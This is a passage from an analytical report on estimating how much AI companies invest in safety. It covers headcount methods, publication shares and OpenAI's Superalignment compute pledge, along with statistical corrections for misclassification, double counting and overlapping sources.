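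| Count | Date | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai, for Olson | March 2026 | Anyone found to work full time on safe and trustworthy AI, including security, temporary fellows and bug bounty participants | 373 at four companies, 119 of them at Anthropic |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability | 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI |
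| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | Staff working on the risks of future AGI | About 16 at OpenAI, down from about 30 |

Staff growth, undercounting and a broader definition could together explain why Glass.ai counted 119 people and McAleese only 40. According to Palazzolo, Anthropic had only about 300 employees in December 2023, so its workforce was growing by roughly 60% every six months. If the safety teams grew at the same rate, 40 people in September would have become 64 by March. If McAleese also missed as many people at Anthropic as he apparently did at Google DeepMind, the total would be 85. The broader definition would then have to explain only the other 34. This is weak support for either count, though, because an analyst with three adjustable explanations could reconcile almost any two numbers.

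The gap is bigger at the other companies. McAleese counted 45 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while Glass.ai counted 254 at those two and xAI. Unless xAI has a very large safety staff, either Glass.ai's definition includes many more people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than McAleese's does, or one of the counts is badly wrong.

An informal list of Google DeepMind's safety teams, which the GitHub user g-leech (2025) posted in December, shows how a count could depend on the definition of safety staff. The AGI Safety and Alignment group includes interpretability and the oversight of advanced models. The Frontier Safety group assesses risks, works on loss of control, and handles protective measures such as banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. The list also has Gemini Safety, a team called Voices of All in Alignment, and two councils. McAleese's rule clearly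 covers the interpretability researchers but probably not the people who ban accounts, whom Glass.ai would count. The list has no headcounts, so it can't show how much of the gap this difference explains.

### Correcting for misclassified people

Any search of public profiles misses some people who work on safety and includes some who don't. An analyst who knows roughly how often each error happens can correct for both with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

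Sensitivity is the fraction of real safety staff that the search finds. Specificity is the fraction of all other staff that it correctly leaves out. The people it reports are the safety staff it found plus the others it included by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

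The observed share for Glass.ai is 373 out of 11,000, or 3.39%. Suppose the search found 60% of safety staff and correctly excluded 99% of everyone else. The true share would then be (0.0339 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1), or about 4.1%. If the search correctly excluded only 97% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.7%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Actual safety staff | People included by mistake |
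|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5.7% | 622 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 4.1% | 446 | 106 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.7% | 296 | 107 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.7% | 75 | 328 |

These error rates are assumptions, and nobody has published measured ones for Glass.ai's search. But the table shows that false positives affect the estimate more than missed safety staff do. Raising the assumed sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the estimated true share by about a third, while lowering the assumed specificity by two percentage points cuts it by more than four fifths. False positives matter more because almost everyone at these companies does something other than safety, so each percentage point in the false positive rate adds more than 100 people to a list of 373.

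Glass.ai was generous in handling generic titles, so false positives are a concern. If 3,000 of the 11,000 employees had titles like "member of technical staff", and the search wrongly counted one in ten of them as safety staff, that alone would add 300 people to the count and lower specificity to about 0.97.

Still, the 0.7% scenario looks unlikely, because it requires 328 of the 373 people, or about seven in eight, to have been counted by mistake. Anyone with Glass.ai's list could test this by checking a few dozen of the profiles. If about 70% belonged to safety staff, specificity would be near 0.99, and if only one in eight did, it would be near 0.97. Olson's column doesn't mention such a check.

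Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it depends on people who aren't on the list. Analysts can take a group already known to work on safety, such as people who wrote a company's recent safety papers, and check how many of them the search found. Published researchers are easier to find than most of their colleagues, so this would probably overstate sensitivity.

Anthropic's complaint about the count of 119 can be read as a claim that the search had low sensitivity. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees and the search had a specificity of 0.99, a count of 119 would correspond to 168 actual safety staff at a sensitivity of 0.6, and to about 340 at 0.3. The second figure would justify the word "materially", but only Anthropic has the records to show whether that figure is right.

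The formula also assumes that everyone on the list is an employee, so an analyst should remove outside bug bounty participants before applying it. If 30 of the 373 were outside participants, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.6%.

### Shares of published research

Publications are easier to find than people, because companies put them on their websites with titles and dates. In January 2026 a blogger used them to estimate what share of publications at three companies were about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

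The author gave each title to Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, and asked for the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. Rounding discards information about borderline work. If ten papers each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them should be, but rounding counts none. Titles can also be misleading. *Putting up Bumpers* is a post from Anthropic's alignment researchers, but the title alone gives a model little reason to connect it with safety.

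The author then fitted a separate spline regression for each company. His splines are straight segments joined end to end, so the estimate for any month also draws on publications from the months around it. The model is binomial, meaning it treats each publication as a coin toss whose probability of landing on "safety" can change over time. He added confidence intervals at level 0.1, which presumably means 90% intervals.

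The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic, where the author describes a "very robust downwards trend". He concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too thin for much confidence in a ranking. OpenAI published 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year. If half of them were about safety, a 90% interval for the safety share in a single year would extend roughly 34 percentage points either way. On the same assumption, it would extend about 20 points for Anthropic, with 17 posts a year, and about 9 for Google DeepMind, with 78 papers a year. Using data from neighbouring years narrows the intervals, but the study's intervals for different companies still overlap or nearly overlap. They also cover only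 random variation, not classification errors.

The author who found a decline in Anthropic's share of safety posts hadn't searched the company's separate alignment blog. A reader pointed out that many safety posts appear only there and listed about fifteen examples. If, for example, 16 of the 40 posts on the main site in some period were about safety, adding 15 from the alignment blog would raise the share from 40% to 56%. If safety researchers had been moving their posts to the second blog over the years, the main site would show a decline even if Anthropic's research hadn't changed. The author suggests the share may also have fallen because product teams, such as the one behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had begun to publish more.

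The comparison with Google DeepMind is weaker still, because a paper index and a company blog contain different things. An index lists papers whether or not the company wants to promote them, while blog posts have to interest customers and the press. The author thinks that OpenAI is more selective about what it posts than Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind's safety share is closer to how its researchers spend their time. But Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers that share. The study counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a large team a year, which the author considers its biggest fault.

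Academic studies have dealt with some of these problems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini model abstracts as well as titles. They also split each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Before that adjustment, they found 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025.

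Their table lists a total of 2,157 generative AI papers from these companies, which would make the safety share 17.8%. But the table's company and university totals add up to 8,261, while the full dataset has 9,439 papers. The difference is 1,178, which is the number of safety papers, so the totals seem to leave those papers out. If they do, the companies' safety share is 383 out of 2,540, or 15.1%.

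Both figures depend on a broad definition. Strauss and colleagues include research on making models more reliable and on problems that appear once customers are using them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only work on making AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper on reducing factual errors in a chatbot's answers could easily meet only the broad definition. Even with a narrow definition, it is difficult to treat companies alike. A reader from Google DeepMind listed three interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues had missed, and said that his team also had blog posts as good as the Anthropic ones they had included. A commenter on a forum post about the study objected that counting papers ignores their quality.

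Conference papers are a more uniform unit, since they have all passed peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 of them from ten major venues between 2020 and 2025. But it reports the safety share by year and venue, not by company, and excludes company research published only on blogs.

None of these methods can correct for research that companies don't publish. Suppose a company produces 100 safety results and 900 capability results in a year. If it publishes 60 of the safety results and 45 of the capability results, safety makes up 57% of its publications but 10% of its research. If it becomes more cautious the next year and publishes 30 safety results, safety's share of publications drops to 40% even though the research stays the same. Such a change is plausible. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and *How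 Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind said they found it harder to get permission to publish.

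## A pledge against testimony: OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. Less than a year later, people familiar with the team doing this research told a reporter that it had received far less than that. In a reply to US senators, OpenAI said it was keeping the pledge. The two accounts could both be true, because the pledge can be read in several ways and the testimony contradicts only some of them.

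### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence.

The 20% therefore applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 and excludes anything it acquired afterwards. Later that month, on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike likewise described the pledge as 20% of the compute "secured so far". 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, described a larger pledge when it introduced its own interview with Leike, telling listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

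"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also capacity it had under contract for later delivery. OpenAI's chief financial officer writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, which fits the wider meaning. If OpenAI's contracts in July 2023 covered three times the capacity it was running, the wider meaning would make the pledge three times as large.

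The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous, and its two readings differ by a factor of four. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023. Under one reading, it would set aside 20 of them for the whole four years, giving the researchers 80 chip-years. Under the other, it would give them 20 chip-years in total, which it could do by lending them five chips for four years.

The announcement also leaves some doubt about which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. The pledge was therefore to a research problem, and other teams working on it could presumably share the compute. However, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that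 the 20% excluded those efforts.

### What insiders reported

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

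The sources also said that the Superalignment team got its chips through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but the sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

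One source told Kahn that the team never had a clear metric for the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The 1% or 2% is part of a hypothetical schedule, not a measurement of what the team got.

Two years later, a similar range appeared as a claim about what the team actually received. In a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered the New Yorker article on 6 April. Tech Brew's summary gives the same range, but it retells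 the same article and adds no new evidence.

OpenAI disputed part of the New Yorker's account. The researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and Farrow and Marantz note OpenAI's disagreement directly after that claim. Judging by that placement, OpenAI was disputing the reason for the poor hardware, not the 1–2% figure.

Some of the testimony is on the record, though neither Leike nor Saunders gave a percentage. When Leike resigned, he posted that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, told the Senate in written testimony in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

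The testimony about the shortage is well supported, because Leike and Saunders confirm it under their own names. The 1–2% figure is harder to know, because calculating it requires the company's total compute as well as the team's. A team leader who attended budget meetings might have seen both numbers, while a researcher might have picked up the range from colleagues. It is unclear from the quoted passage how the four people knew the figure or which months it covers.

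Kahn's sources may have been biased, since almost any research team would like more chips, and people who lost a budget dispute may remember it as more one-sided than it was. But they also had reason to keep quiet, because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the equity of former staff who criticised it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never enforced this clause.

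Kahn's sources also disagreed about timing. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost much of his influence once Altman returned. The sixth said the problems had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the sources coordinated their accounts, but it doesn't make them independent, and some may have spoken to the New Yorker too. If the five are right, the team's share of compute changed over time, and a single range of 1–2% doesn't show the change.

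### A fixed pledge in a growing fleet

The pledge's share of OpenAI's compute also depends on how fast that compute grew. Suppose again that OpenAI had 100 chips at the time of the pledge and doubled its fleet every year. A reserve of 20 chips would be 20% of the fleet at first, 10% after one year and 5% after two. If OpenAI instead owed a total of 20 chip-years, spread evenly over four years, the researchers would have five chips throughout, and their share would be 5% at first, 2.5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

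OpenAI grew faster than this. Friar gives its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as end-of-year values. By these figures, its electrical power roughly tripled each year. Newer chips do more calculations with the same power, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth in computing power at around fourfold a year.

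| Growth per year | What OpenAI owes | Share at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Reserve of 20% of the 2023 fleet | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Twofold | Fixed total, spread over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Threefold (OpenAI's power capacity) | Reserve of 20% of the 2023 fleet | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Threefold (OpenAI's power capacity) | Fixed total, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
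| Fourfold (OpenAI's computing power) | Reserve of 20% of the 2023 fleet | 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourfold (OpenAI's computing power) | Fixed total, spread over four years | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |

The threefold rows use Friar's figures and so start from the end of 2023. The real starting point was almost six months earlier, when the fleet was presumably smaller. If "secured" meant only chips in use, the promised amount was also smaller.

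By the second year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while devoting about 2% of its capacity to the work. A critic who compared that 2% with "20% of compute" would wrongly find a tenfold shortfall. But OpenAI disbanded the team about ten and a half months after the pledge. At threefold annual growth, the fleet would have been about 2.6 times its original size by then. A reserve of 20% would have shrunk to 7.7% of the fleet, and an evenly spread total would have gone from 5% to 1.9%.

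### Which readings the testimony refutes

| Reading of the pledge | What the team was due, as a share of OpenAI's compute at the time | Does the testimony refute that OpenAI delivered it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, growing with the fleet | 20% throughout | Yes |
| Reserve of 20% of the July 2023 fleet | 20%, falling to about 8% | Yes |
| Fixed total, spread evenly over four years | 5%, falling to about 2% | Fortune's doesn't; the New Yorker's suggests a shortfall |
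| Fixed total, mostly in the final year | Very little before mid-2026 | No |
| Fixed amount for safety work across the company | Nothing in particular | No |

Kahn's sources measured the team's compute against what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, so later growth in the fleet can't explain the shortfall they described. If OpenAI had promised to hold 20% in reserve for the team, and the six sources told the truth, it broke the promise. However, a team that received 5% a year for four years would also never have had close to 20% at any one time, so the Fortune testimony is compatible with OpenAI delivering the full amount in equal yearly shares.

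The New Yorker's range of 1–2% allows a stricter test because it is numerical. Under an even spread, and assuming threefold growth, the team was due about 3% of all the compute OpenAI used during the team's lifetime. If it got 1–2%, it received between a third and two thirds of that share. If the four people were thinking of the team's last weeks, when 1.9% was due, the top of their range, 2%, would be enough.

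The old hardware could make the shortfall larger. If the 1–2% is a share of chips, and the team's chips did half as many calculations as the company's average chip, the team had only 0.5–1% of the computing power. Read narrowly, though, the pledge covered only chips secured by July 2023, which would be old by 2024, so OpenAI could have kept it without giving the team any new chips. But a fair fifth of the 2023 fleet would have included some of the better chips, so giving the team the worst cluster would still have fallen short.

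Testimony from 2024 cannot refute a schedule that puts most of the compute in the final year, which ends in July 2027. Such a schedule would also fit the announced research plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher first and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. A team of a few dozen people might have had little use for a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year. If that compute grew fourfold during 2024 to reach Epoch AI's estimate of about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would be 20,000, or 800 for each of the roughly 25 people who remained when the team closed.

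But the refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it was getting, and Kahn reports that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI appears not to have told the team about any plan to deliver most of the compute later.

One detail in the New Yorker's account favours the larger readings of the pledge. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had little reason to call it unrealistic if she understood it as 5% of the 2023 fleet per year, or as due mainly in 2027. But this is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and Murati may have been giving her own opinion rather than company policy.

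Farrow and Marantz also put the value of the pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars. A reserve of 20,000 H100-equivalents running for four years would use about 700 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price implied by OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, that would cost $1.4 billion. A fixed total would cost a quarter of this, or $350 million. The New Yorker's figure therefore fits a reserve better than a fixed total, but chip prices were different in 2023, and a wider meaning of "secured" would raise both amounts.

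### How OpenAI restated the pledge

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

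OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In his letter, Kwon kept the limit to computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". He also claimed that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than the work of a single team. The next day, Altman repeated the company-wide version without the limit in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

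| Statement | Share of what | For which work | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the entire company | Not given |

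So OpenAI restated the pledge much more broadly, as covering safety work across the company. Kwon was right that the original 2023 pledge wasn't only for one team, since it mentioned contributions from many teams. But those teams were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and nothing in the announcement suggests that making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests would count.

Widening the definition can close a gap without any change in how a company uses its chips. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and gave two to the Superalignment team and 18 to testing and safeguarding its current products. It would have delivered a tenth of the 20-chip reserve under the original wording but all of it under Kwon's, which counts safety work across the whole company. The insiders' testimony can't refute Kwon's claim because they were describing only one team's compute.

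The wider version also gets easier to satisfy every year. A reserve of 20% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 would be 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1% of its capacity two years later. If monitoring customers' use of its models counts as a safety effort, the monitoring alone might use more than 2% of capacity.

Taken literally, Altman's post was a larger promise in one respect, because it referred to the company's current computing resources. Twenty per cent of those would have been 0.12 gigawatts by the end of 2024, three times the amount based on the 2023 fleet. But he introduced it with "as we said last july", so he was probably abbreviating the old pledge rather than making a new one.

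### The alignment team in 2026

After the New Yorker article came out, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected to the impression that the company had given up on alignment. According to thezvi, roon wrote that the alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He added that he is on the team and should know.

This claim doesn't contradict the testimony about the Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, and roon was describing its alignment research almost two years later, when the company had several times as much compute. He also gave a rank rather than a share of compute. If OpenAI divided its research compute among 30 programmes and gave most of it to two or three of them, a programme with 3% could easily be among the largest users. Someone on the team would know roughly how many chips it has, but would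 need to know how much compute other teams have to be sure of its rank.

The growth of OpenAI's fleet affects whether the company can still keep the pledge, which runs until July 2027. If the pledge meant a fixed total of 20% of one year's output from the fleet at the end of 2023, it comes to 0.04 gigawatt-years, which OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in about eight days. If it meant reserving 20% of the 2023 fleet for four years, it comes to about a month of the later fleet's output. A well-supplied alignment team could therefore make up the missing amount quickly, but too late for the researchers who had left because they couldn't get chips.

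The newer work would count towards the original pledge only if it is superintelligence alignment. When asked whether the team worked on existential safety, roon answered "no more or less than the original superalignment team", and cited examples such as research on detecting deceptive behaviour and supervising models' reasoning. In thezvi's view, most of this research helps to align present or near-future models, and was never a promising route to aligning superintelligence. He suggests the same may have been true of the original team's work. If so, the definition is too vague to exclude much of what OpenAI's current team does.

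### Definition, fact and the missing records

It is fairly certain that the team got much less than a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Several people, some of them named, have described this, and neither of OpenAI's 2024 statements gave a figure that contradicts it. The exact share is less certain, because the 1–2% estimate comes from four unnamed people in one article.

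Most of the gap between 20% and 1–2% comes from differing definitions. If the pledge was a fixed total to be spread evenly, threefold growth in compute lowers the share due over the team's lifetime from 20% to about 3%, which is still 1.5 to 3 times the share given in the testimony. But the choice of definition isn't neutral, because OpenAI wrote the pledge, let employees and the public understand it as a large promise, and adopted a broader definition of eligible work only after reporters had asked where the compute was. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which it could hardly have been if staff had expected 1% or 2% until 2026.

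An analyst can use the 1–2% as an estimate of one team's share of all compute between July 2023 and May 2024. If half of OpenAI's compute went to research at that time, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the team had 2–4% of research compute. That is below the 6% that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, but Anthropic counted safety work across the company. A fair comparison would include the compute of OpenAI's other safety teams, but no public figure exists for that.

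OpenAI could settle most of the dispute from its own records. Whatever its leadership approved before the announcement should show how many chip-hours the 20% came to, whether contracted compute counted, when the compute was due and which teams could use it. The quarterly budgets that Kahn describes, and usage logs by project and chip type, would show what OpenAI delivered. If Kahn's source was right that there was never a clear metric, the approval may have been no more precise than the announcement. The logs would then show how much compute each safety team received, but not whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

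## Counting the same people, money or evidence twice

One researcher may appear on two lists of safety staff, and counting that person twice makes the total too high, as does counting a payment twice. The unnamed insiders who described OpenAI's compute to Fortune and the New Yorker may also include some of the same people. If they do, treating the two reports as independent evidence makes an estimate look more certain than it is.

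### One record per person or payment

In 2022, McAleese estimated the number of AI safety researchers by adding people at organisations to people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. A reader checked eight of that year's top authors on the forum and concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of them twice, because they also worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and made a new category for about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations.

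McAleese's 2025 dataset listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A reader who noticed this wondered whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake and promised to delete a row. His total for active organisations went from 620 to 604. The difference of 16 matches neither row, so he must have changed other entries too. The two entries also differed by a factor of four, which shows how rough the individual figures are.

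An organisation can appear on two lists without its staff being counted twice. McAleese counts 50 FTE of technical work and 25 FTE of non-technical work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is correct if those are 75 different people, or if the time of staff who do both is divided between the lists.

The remedy is to keep one record for each person, payment or block of compute, and to divide it into fractions that sum to one. Strauss and colleagues did this for papers when they split each one among its authors' institutions. The same rule works for other resources, as these invented cases show:

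| Resource | Where it appears | Single record |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who splits her week between an AI company and a university | Staff lists of both | 0.5 FTE at each |
| Fellow who spends four months of the year on a company's safety team | The company's staff list and the fellowship's | One third of an FTE on safety, two thirds on other activities |
| $10 million grant to a non-profit, which passes $2 million of it to a university lab | Accounts of the funder, the non-profit and the lab, adding up to $22 million | $8 million at the non-profit, $2 million at the lab |
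| Misuse classifier that uses 4 million chip-hours | Reports of the safety team and the product team | 4 million chip-hours, in one category or divided between the two |

In the grant example, the analyst counts money where someone finally spends it, which suits an estimate of how much safety work takes place. To estimate what the funder invests, the analyst should count all $10 million at the funder and nothing at later recipients. Either method avoids double counting if the analyst applies it to every payment.

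A company can check its compute figures for double counting because it knows how many chip-hours it had. If the invented company Larkfield had 100 million chip-hours and its departments report a combined 104 million, at least 4 million were counted twice. An outsider counting people usually has no such total, but can estimate one from the overlap between lists if they contain names.

### What the overlap says about missing people

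Suppose an analyst wants to know how many people work on safety at a company. A search of staff profiles finds 120 names, and the author lists of the company's safety papers contain 80, of which 40 are also in the profiles. Adding the two gives 200, but removing the duplicates leaves 160 distinct people. Some safety staff will be on neither list.

Statisticians estimate the number of missing people with a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. With lists of n1 and n2 people who have m people in common, the formula is:

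estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

Here it gives 120 × 80 / 40, or 240. The profile search found 40 of the 80 authors, or half. If it also found half of everyone else, its 120 names are half of the true total. The two lists together contain 160 different people, so about 80 are missing from both. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 40 people in either direction.

*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) lists the conditions for the formula to work. Nobody may join or leave the group between the two lists. Being on one list must not change a person's chance of being on the other, and at least one list must be equally likely to include each member of the group. Neither list may contain duplicates or people who don't belong to the group, and the analyst must match the names perfectly.

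Staff lists are unlikely to be independent or to give everyone an equal chance of appearing. Researchers who publish a lot tend to keep their profiles up to date because they want others to find them, while an engineer who maintains a monitoring system may have neither papers nor a profile. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that such differences create a positive dependence between lists. People who are easy to find turn up on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

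In the example, suppose the company really has 300 safety staff, half of them well known and half hard to find:

| Group | Safety staff | On the profile list | On the author list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 150 | 90 | 60 | 36 |
| Hard to find | 150 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| Everyone | 300 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The bottom row has the same 120, 80 and 40 as before, so the formula still gives 240, which is 60 too few. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct 150 both times (90 × 60 / 36 and 30 × 20 / 4). An analyst can reduce the error by sorting people into groups, such as researchers and engineers, whose members are about equally easy to find, though some differences will remain within each group.

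Lists can also depend on each other because their compilers share information. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes this problem in Norway, where a doctor who learns that the police and the labour inspectorate are handling a death at work is more likely to record it as work-related. Glass.ai and McAleese both used LinkedIn, so anyone without a LinkedIn profile was more likely to be missing from both counts. Dependence can also be negative, for example if someone compiles a list to find people an earlier list missed. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.

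Analysts can't tell from two lists alone how dependent the lists are on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use French health records, therefore recommends using at least three. Suppose a third list names 50 of the company's safety staff who have spoken at conferences. If 15 of the 30 speakers on the profile list are also on the author list, but only 4 of the other 20 are, the profile and author lists are clearly not independent.

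Matching errors can be just as damaging. False matches make the total too low. If 10 of the 40 shared names belong to pairs of different people, the true overlap is 30 and the estimate should be 320 instead of 240. Missed matches make the total too high. If the analyst missed 10, perhaps because of nicknames or different spellings, the overlap should be 50 and the estimate 192. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, which used capture-recapture to estimate deaths in Yemen, mentions that both errors could occur because many people there share names and informants didn't always remember full names correctly. An analyst with a few hundred AI researchers can check each match by hand, using employers and co-authors as well as names.

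People who don't belong on a list also distort the result. If 20 of the 80 authors were outside collaborators, and none of them were on the profile list, the correct estimate would be 120 × 60 / 40, or 180.

Analysts can't yet apply the method to the two main staff counts, because McAleese gives a number for each organisation rather than names to match with Glass.ai's list. Even with names, someone hired in January could appear only on the later list, since the counts are six months apart. At companies growing this fast, such hires would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

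### Tracing reports back to their sources

Double-counted evidence is harder to spot than double-counted staff, because two articles can look quite different and still depend on the same source. In 2022, another reader of McAleese's estimate noticed that two popular introductions to AI safety both said that about 300 people worked in the field. One of them, by 80,000 Hours, apparently relied only on a database called AI Watch, and the other cited it among a few sources. Their agreement was therefore little reason to trust the figure. The reader also named five researchers and four organisations missing from the database.

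A source tree makes such connections visible. The analyst starts with each article, asks where it got the claim, and continues until reaching someone who saw the thing directly or a document that recorded it. For the claims about the Superalignment team's compute, the tree looks like this:

- One unnamed person from the team
  - TechCrunch's report, May 2024
    - OODA Loop, a news site that carried an excerpt
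    - TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*
- About six unnamed people familiar with the team's work (unknown: whether they include TechCrunch's source)
  - Kahn's report in Fortune, May 2024
    - Quartz, which also used Leike's posts
    - Shacknews' *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI*
    - The five senators' letter to OpenAI, July 2024
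- Jan Leike, under his own name
  - His posts on resigning, May 2024
- Saunders, under his own name (unknown: whether he also spoke to reporters anonymously)
  - His written testimony to the Senate, September 2024
- Four unnamed people who worked on or closely with the team, and a researcher who described its old chips (unknown: whether the researcher is one of the four, and whether any of them also spoke to TechCrunch or Fortune)
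  - The New Yorker's article, 2026
    - Semafor, Tech Brew and thezvi

Of the 13 publications in the tree, eight only repeat what the other five reported. The 20% pledge comes from a separate source, OpenAI's announcement. Every article that mentions the figure got it from there, directly or indirectly, so their agreement on it isn't evidence of what the team received.

The number of witnesses is uncertain too. If nobody is counted twice, there are about 14. But TechCrunch's source, Saunders and everyone who spoke to the New Yorker could be among Fortune's six sources and Leike, which would leave only seven. Some overlap is likely because few people knew how much compute the team had. If 30 people knew and reporters picked sources at random, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of the New Yorker's four had also spoken to Fortune. The real chance is probably higher, because someone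 willing to talk to one reporter is more likely to talk to another. The same dependence makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

Different claims in an article can also rest on different numbers of people. All six of Kahn's sources confirmed the shortfall, but only five said it got worse after November 2023, and only one described the lack of a clear metric. An analyst should draw a separate tree for each claim rather than attribute every claim to all six sources.

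### The effective number of sources

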